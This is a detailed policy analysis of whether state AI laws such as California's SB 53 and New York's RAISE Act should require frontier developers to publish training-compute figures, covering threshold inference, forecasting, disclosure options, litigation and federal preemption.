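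Google also said that it endorses the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that it helped found. The Forum's *Issue Brief* settles some questions that SB 53 leaves open. It excludes from the count discarded versions and branches of a model, as well as operations that a developer repeats only to save memory. Google thus has a method for producing a comparable figure but has decided not to publish one.

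### What a model's legal status shows

Even without published figures, readers who know that either state's law covers a model can infer from the legal definition that its training took more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no upper limit, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations has the same status as one trained with 10^27. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, frontier training compute would take about 16 months to grow from the first amount to the second.

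A series of covered models is no more informative about growth. Suppose that three developers each release one covered model a year:

| Year | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | What readers know of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | More than 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
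| Yearly change | 1.2 times | 5 times | Half | Unknown |

If developer A's training runs barely grew, developer B's kept pace with the frontier and developer C's shrank, the public record would be the same for all three. To calculate even a minimum growth rate, readers need a maximum size for the earlier training run and a minimum size for the later one. Knowing that the law covers a model gives them only a minimum, so the ratio between the sizes of two covered models' training runs could be any positive number.

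### What a dated first crossing would add

A developer's first covered model is more useful, provided that readers have a figure for an earlier model that was below the threshold. The minimum growth rate is then:

yearly growth ≥ (10^26 ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between the models)

If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and released its first covered model two years later, its training compute grew at least fivefold to reach the 10^26 threshold. That means compute grew by an average factor of at least about 2.2 a year (the square root of five). If the developer's largest model was still below the threshold after two years, average growth was at most about 2.2-fold a year.

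The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of 2 × 10^25. If that estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the minimum growth could be from 1.3 to 3.9 times a year, and a careful analyst would claim only 1.3. If it could be off by a factor of ten, the earlier model might already have been over the threshold, and the calculation would give no minimum.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If Anthropic had confirmed a covered model exactly a year later, the minimum growth in training compute over that year would have been anywhere from none to ninefold, depending on the true figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

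The same method works for the industry's largest models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, came out 23 months earlier. If both estimates are right, the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of at least 2.2 a year in between. Epoch AI estimates that the actual growth factor is more than twice that, so even a correct crossing date can give only a loose lower bound on growth.

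### Why the first reports do not date the crossing

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly a year after Grok-3's release, and did not require reports on models that developers had already deployed. A company's first report under the act therefore covers its first release of a new or substantially modified covered model since that date. The company may have crossed the threshold long before.

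Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2024, crossed the threshold in March 2025 and published its first report under SB 53 in March 2026. An analyst who took the report's date as the date of the crossing would calculate that the developer's training compute grew at least 2.2-fold a year. The developer actually crossed the threshold after one year, so its training compute grew at least fivefold in that year. The analyst's figure would still be correct as a minimum for average annual growth over the two years, but it would be much too low for the first year.

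Statisticians call such data left-censored, meaning that the event may have happened before anyone began recording. This most affects the companies with the largest models, because they are the most likely to have crossed the threshold early. The act could yield a usable date for a company that was still below the threshold at the start of 2026, as long as the company identified its first covered model. New York's public list will have the same weakness for companies that crossed before 2027.

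### Why a published report does not prove coverage

A report's date is usable only if the reader knows the report is on a covered model, and SB 53 does not require the developer to say so. Readers can't infer it from the existence of a model card, because developers also publish cards for much smaller models, as NVIDIA did for one at 1.5% of the threshold.

How much a card reveals depends on how often the developer publishes cards for smaller models. If it always does, a new card is no evidence of coverage. If it publishes one for every covered model and for 80% of the others, a card raises an even chance that the model is covered to only 56%:

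1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.56

A missing card is stronger evidence. The act requires a developer to publish the information for every covered model it deploys, so a deployed model without a card is probably below the threshold, unless the developer is late or breaking the law.

A link to the company's SB 53 framework, like the one in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, makes it only somewhat more likely that the law covers the model. A statement that the document is the SB 53 transparency report for a frontier model would confirm that the law covers it, but would show only that the model's training compute was above the legal minimum.

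### Counting covered models

The states do not publish the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which analysts might have used to follow the growth of training. The best guide is Epoch AI's May 2025 projection. Its median forecast was 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it set a record, attracted many citations, cost a great deal to train, had many users or was otherwise historically important.

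Epoch AI based its projection on a forecast of the compute used in each year's largest training run, which it derived from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then forecast how many notable models developers would release each year and assigned them compute relative to the largest run, following the pattern since 2010, in which a few models use nearly as much as the largest run and many use far less. The totals are the number of models above 10^26.

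The projection shows why a count of models above 10^26 operations is a poor measure of growth. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030. The count triples in 2026, grows by a factor of 2.7 in 2027 and then by an average factor of 1.7 a year. Its growth slows because the threshold falls further behind the largest runs. By 2030, 10^26 operations is an average amount of compute for a notable model, so the count depends mainly on how many models developers release rather than on how large the biggest ones are.

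In the early years, the count of models above 10^26 operations depends most on how many developers train models close in size to the largest. If ten companies each released their first model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a count of 10 would double even if the largest training run did not grow. Epoch AI's less and more ambitious scenarios, which differ in the number of competitors as well as in investment, give about 10 and 80 models by 2027. A count of 40 could therefore fit rapid growth at a few companies or slower growth at many. Forecasts for lower thresholds also span a wide range. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

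Several features of Epoch AI's data make the count too low as a measure of how many models the laws cover:

- **Notability.** Of at least 324 models that Epoch AI thought likely to be above 10^23 operations, only 156 were notable. Models near the frontier nearly always qualify, so this matters more for 10^26 as the frontier moves on.
- **Secrecy and delay.** The data contain only models that the public knows about, and developers often announce a model well after training it.
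- **Missing figures.** In 2023 there were 70 notable base models, but Epoch AI had compute values for only 44. It expects this gap to make little difference to the projection.
- **Variants.** Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. SB 53 would require a separate report on a substantially modified version of a covered model.

Errors in the estimates can instead raise a count. More models lie just below a high threshold than just above it, so mistakes tend to add more models to the count than they remove. Suppose that 20 models took 5 × 10^25 operations and five took 2 × 10^26, and that analysts place one in five of each group on the wrong side of the threshold. They would wrongly include four models, leave out one, and count eight when the true number is five.

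The search for candidates can introduce bias. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed that threshold. This method can miss a large model that performs badly. It also selects small models that perform well for closer examination, which may not reveal their true size.

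Distillation weakens the link between the count and what models can do because, according to Epoch AI, policies typically include only the compute used to train the student model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a developer achieved the same saving with a teacher trained on 10^27 operations, training the student would take 3 × 10^25, and the student would not appear in the count. That saving may not carry over to today's models, but any large saving would have a similar effect.

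According to thezvi, OpenAI released the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the kind of error that scaling laws relate to compute. If that error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, an 8% fall in error corresponds to about five times the effective compute, but an outsider cannot tell from perplexity alone how much of the gain came from more operations.

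## Whether states should require a published compute figure

A state could fill most of these gaps by also requiring the transparency report to include the number of operations used to train the model. Most objections to this requirement apply most strongly to publishing an exact figure on launch day. A yes-or-no statement at launch, followed a year later by a range, would address many of these objections and still give readers much more information than they have now. California's Legislature could impose such a duty, New York's regulator might be able to, and Congress could block both states from doing so.

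### The case for publication

SB 53 contains an argument for publication. When the California Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions, it must aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to the section of the law reproduced on its web page about the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The current definition falls short of that aim for any model near the threshold of 10^26 operations, because outsiders can only estimate its training compute. They could compare a published figure with the threshold.

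A requirement to publish training compute would expose a developer's undercount only if it also applied to models below the 10^26-operation threshold. Otherwise, a developer that wrongly put its model at 9 × 10^25 operations would publish neither a report nor a figure. A state would therefore have to require a figure for every large model that a frontier developer releases, say from 3 × 10^25 operations upwards.

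A published compute figure would also still be the developer's own claim. But publishing a specific false figure is riskier for a company than staying silent, because its engineers and cloud providers may know the real one. That risk would matter only if the state penalised false compute figures, which SB 53's rule on false statements probably does not do.

Published compute figures could also improve forecasts. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, write that the act is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Compute figures would be such evidence, because they would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

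Published compute figures would show growth in training compute much more precisely than outside estimates do. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold between two models, and outside estimates of each can be off by a factor of three, the estimated change could be anything from a fall of almost half (5 ÷ 9) to a 45-fold rise (5 × 9). If the developer published both figures to within 20%, the range would narrow to between 3.3 and 7.5 times.

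Requiring the figure would add little work for developers, because they already have to track it to know whether the laws apply. The National Law Review's guide to the RAISE Act already advises them to record their compute assumptions for each model. However, a company whose model took around 10^27 operations can be sure it is over the threshold without an accurate count, so producing one would be extra work. A state could limit that work by asking for only one significant figure.

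Support for transparency extends beyond the laws' sponsors. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Bailey values transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments. By that standard, a compute figure is less useful than a test result, unless a developer's commitments depend on compute, as Anthropic's once did.

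### The case against publication

Google raised the trade-secret objection with Stanford's transparency index, saying that competitors could combine an operation count with other details to work out its approach. The count alone would also have some value to a rival. A rival that learned a leading model had taken 10^27 operations rather than 3 × 10^26 would know that matching the run would cost roughly $1.0 billion to $2.1 billion in chip time at Denain and Wu's prices, rather than $310 million to $620 million.

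However, a total does not reveal how the developer divided its compute between model size and data, or what methods it used. Rivals can also make their own estimates from chip purchases and news reports, probably with better information than the public has, which reduces but does not remove the harm from publishing. The secret also loses value as newer models come out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced it as the company's latest model.

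Other critics doubt that compute is a good indicator of risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, opponents of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could capture routine development while missing smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying abilities. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar argument about SB 53. It says algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer that needed 10^26 operations to reach a given level of ability in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the threshold, would need only about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026.

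This objection applies mainly to using compute as a threshold. States can require developers to publish the figure without treating it as a measure of danger, and legislators need such figures to see how outdated the threshold has become. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, also expects efficiency gains and distillation to make compute thresholds obsolete. Its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft of the California Report, concludes that officials should update thresholds over time. However, a publication requirement limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would produce no data on the small, efficient models that worry the critics.

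The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, because rules based on a model's characteristics quickly become outdated. This approach would make a published compute figure less necessary. If a law covered companies based on, for example, their spending on AI research, outsiders would not need each model's operation count to see who had to comply, though they would still want it for forecasting.

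Unclear counting rules are a more practical problem, because two developers with identical training runs could publish quite different totals. Lawfare urged California's officials to settle the meaning of terms such as "frontier model" before the state's new AI laws took effect, and warned that leaving this to the courts could mean years of uncertainty.

Companies already face these questions when they decide whether SB 53 applies to them, so a publication duty would mostly bring existing disagreements into the open. A state could reduce them by adopting a written method, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, and asking for the total by stage. For example, a developer might report:

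- 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training
- 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, including the generation of answers
- none from an earlier model
- a separate teacher model, whose operations the total excludes

The first two lines add up to 1.2 × 10^26. The last line would show that the developer had used distillation, even if the state never decided whether to count the teacher model's operations. The line for reinforcement learning could include a margin of error.

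### A statement, a range or a delay

Three weaker forms of disclosure would protect developers more than publishing an exact figure at launch would. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 2.4 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, one trained with 1.2 × 10^27.

| Form of disclosure | What the developer publishes | Growth that readers can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact figure at launch | 2.4 × 10^26, then 1.2 × 10^27 | 5 times |
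| Yes-or-no statement | "Above 10^26" for both | Unknown |
| Range | 1 to 3 × 10^26, then 1 to 3 × 10^27 | Between 3.3 and 30 times |
| Exact figure after a year | The same two figures, each a year late | 5 times, a year after the second launch |

A yes-or-no statement about whether a model crossed the 10^26 threshold reveals the least. Anthropic volunteered one when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, so it apparently did not think the answer was worth keeping secret. Such a statement would settle most arguments about which documents are transparency reports. It would also show when a company first crossed the threshold, if the company had said "no" for its earlier models, but not how quickly its training runs grew after that.

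California's training-data law, AB 2013, is a precedent for using ranges. It requires developers of generative AI to state the number of data points in their data sets but allows them to do so "in general ranges", according to the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). For compute, a state could define bands of 1 to 3, 3 to 10 and 10 to 30 times 10^26 operations, and so on.

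The upper limit of a band from 1 to 3 × 10^26 is three times the lower one, whereas even Epoch AI's most confident estimates have an upper limit nine times the lower one. The bands give a poor estimate of growth over one year but a better one over longer periods. If a developer moved from the 1 to 3 × 10^26 band to the 1 to 3 × 10^28 band in three years, its training compute grew between 33-fold and 300-fold, or by an average factor of 3.2 to 6.7 a year.

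Bands also hide small differences in counting, though not large ones. If totals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a 10% disagreement about what to count would move a model into a different band about 8% of the time. Counting a multiply-and-add as two operations instead of one would double the total and change the band about 60% of the time, so the state would have to specify which count to use even with bands.

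Delaying publication protects the figure while it is most useful to competitors. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would be about five times bigger after a year. Forecasters could accept the wait, since they study trends over several years. The delay is a bigger problem for enforcement, because a model could be on the market for a year before anyone noticed that its developer owed a report.

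States could deal with this by combining the two weaker forms, a statement of coverage at launch and a compute range a year later. The public and the Attorney General would know at launch which models the developer considers subject to the law. The range would give forecasters most of what they need, and competitors would learn little from it by then. An exact figure would be better for research, but the extra precision is what a developer could most plausibly defend as a trade secret.

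### California's review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
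3. Whether a developer can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the act will apply to it
4. How simple it is to determine who is covered
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer

The current threshold gives early notice, but outsiders cannot check it. A threshold based on public test scores would be easier to check but would give no notice before training. Publishing the operation count would make the current threshold easier to check without losing the early notice.

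The department cannot require a published compute figure. Its recommendations concern the act's definitions, and such a requirement belongs in the part that lists the contents of transparency reports. The department could point out that outsiders cannot check a model against the 10^26 threshold without a published count, but only the Legislature could then act. Even changes to the definitions need the Legislature's approval, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

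An earlier draft would have allowed faster changes by letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The department collected public comments through an online form until 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish all responses with the senders' names, and told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. A developer that regards its training compute as proprietary therefore could not use the form to tell the department how its models compare with the threshold. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, listed the January deadline but no filed report.

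### New York's rulemaking power

New York offers a more direct route, because DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, can add reporting or publication duties by rule. On its face, that power is broad enough for DIGIT to require a compute figure in the transparency report. Developers post these reports online, so a rule in New York alone would make the figure available to everyone.

A developer could object that the legislature wrote a complete list of items and that the office may fill in details but not add a new kind of disclosure. The office could answer that the act uses compute to define a frontier model, so the figure helps the office administer the law. The office would have a stronger case for requiring a yes-or-no statement of coverage, which discloses only a conclusion the developer must reach to comply.

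Such a rule would also make the two states' documents differ. The Carnegie Endowment considers it a strength that the RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws. One extra line would add little work for companies, since New York defines training compute in the same words as California. The work would increase if the two states later interpreted those words differently and a company had to publish two totals for the same model.

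If DIGIT required developers to publish the figure, they could still redact it as a trade secret, but they would have to justify the redaction. DIGIT could instead collect the figure privately through the disclosure statement that large frontier developers file. That would help the state check whether registered developers had published every required report, but it would help outside forecasters only if DIGIT also published ranges or totals.

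### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI's suit against AB 2013, is the best available test of how courts would treat a compute rule. That law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data that cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources and whether the developer bought or licensed it. In early March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal declined to block enforcement while the case continues.

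xAI argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Judge Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. In his view, they give people information that they can use to choose between AI models. He also rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence the views its models express, because nothing in the law's text suggests that.

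A compute figure would be easier to defend on the second point, since a count of operations contains no opinion, but it might be harder to defend on the first. A customer may reasonably care whether a model learned from copyrighted or personal data, but would seldom choose a model because it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train rather than 2 × 10^26. California would probably have to rely on a different interest, such as letting the public see which models the safety law covers.

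Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label and note that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. The comparison suits a list of data sources better than a count of operations, which measures the computing used to make a product but gives little information about its contents.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed because it lacked detail. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the judge accepted that training data sets could qualify as trade secrets, but found xAI's account "generalized" and "abstract". The company had not shown how its data sets differed from competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries.

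A developer might have a stronger case against publishing an exact operation count, because the count is a single fact the company has kept secret and the company could explain how a particular rival would use it. A range would leave less to argue about. xAI also claimed that forced disclosure could amount to taking its property without compensation. Mondaq notes that AB 2013 covers systems released before the Legislature passed it, whose developers had no warning. A state could avoid that part of the dispute by requiring compute figures only for future models.

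xAI appealed, and California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Even a win for California would settle only whether the state may enforce the law in the meantime. A loss on the speech claim would make any new disclosure duty riskier.

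### Federal preemption

The federal government could make the question moot by overriding state AI laws (preemption). It has tried several times but has not yet passed a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

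In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement saying that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure can still lead a state to weaken its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued.

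The White House has also opposed Utah's HB 286, a bill close to SB 53 that used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In February 2026 the administration told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill later died in the state Senate, but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

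The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers training models above 10^26 operations. If the bill passed with that definition, SB 53 would direct California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with the federal definition, as far as the purposes of the state law allowed.

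Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A duty to publish training compute would probably count as one, especially if a state adopted it after the bill became law. But on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

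The midterm elections made a federal floor more likely than a ban on state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a bill would still need Trump's signature. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

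Industry would prefer one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state definitions create uncertainty for companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal requirement to publish compute figures, all counted the same way, would address Schruers's concern better than separate state rules.

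Under a federal floor, whether a state compute rule survived would depend on what "more protective" means. A developer could argue that publishing an operation count protects no one directly. The state could reply that the safety duties protect people only if someone can tell which models they apply to.
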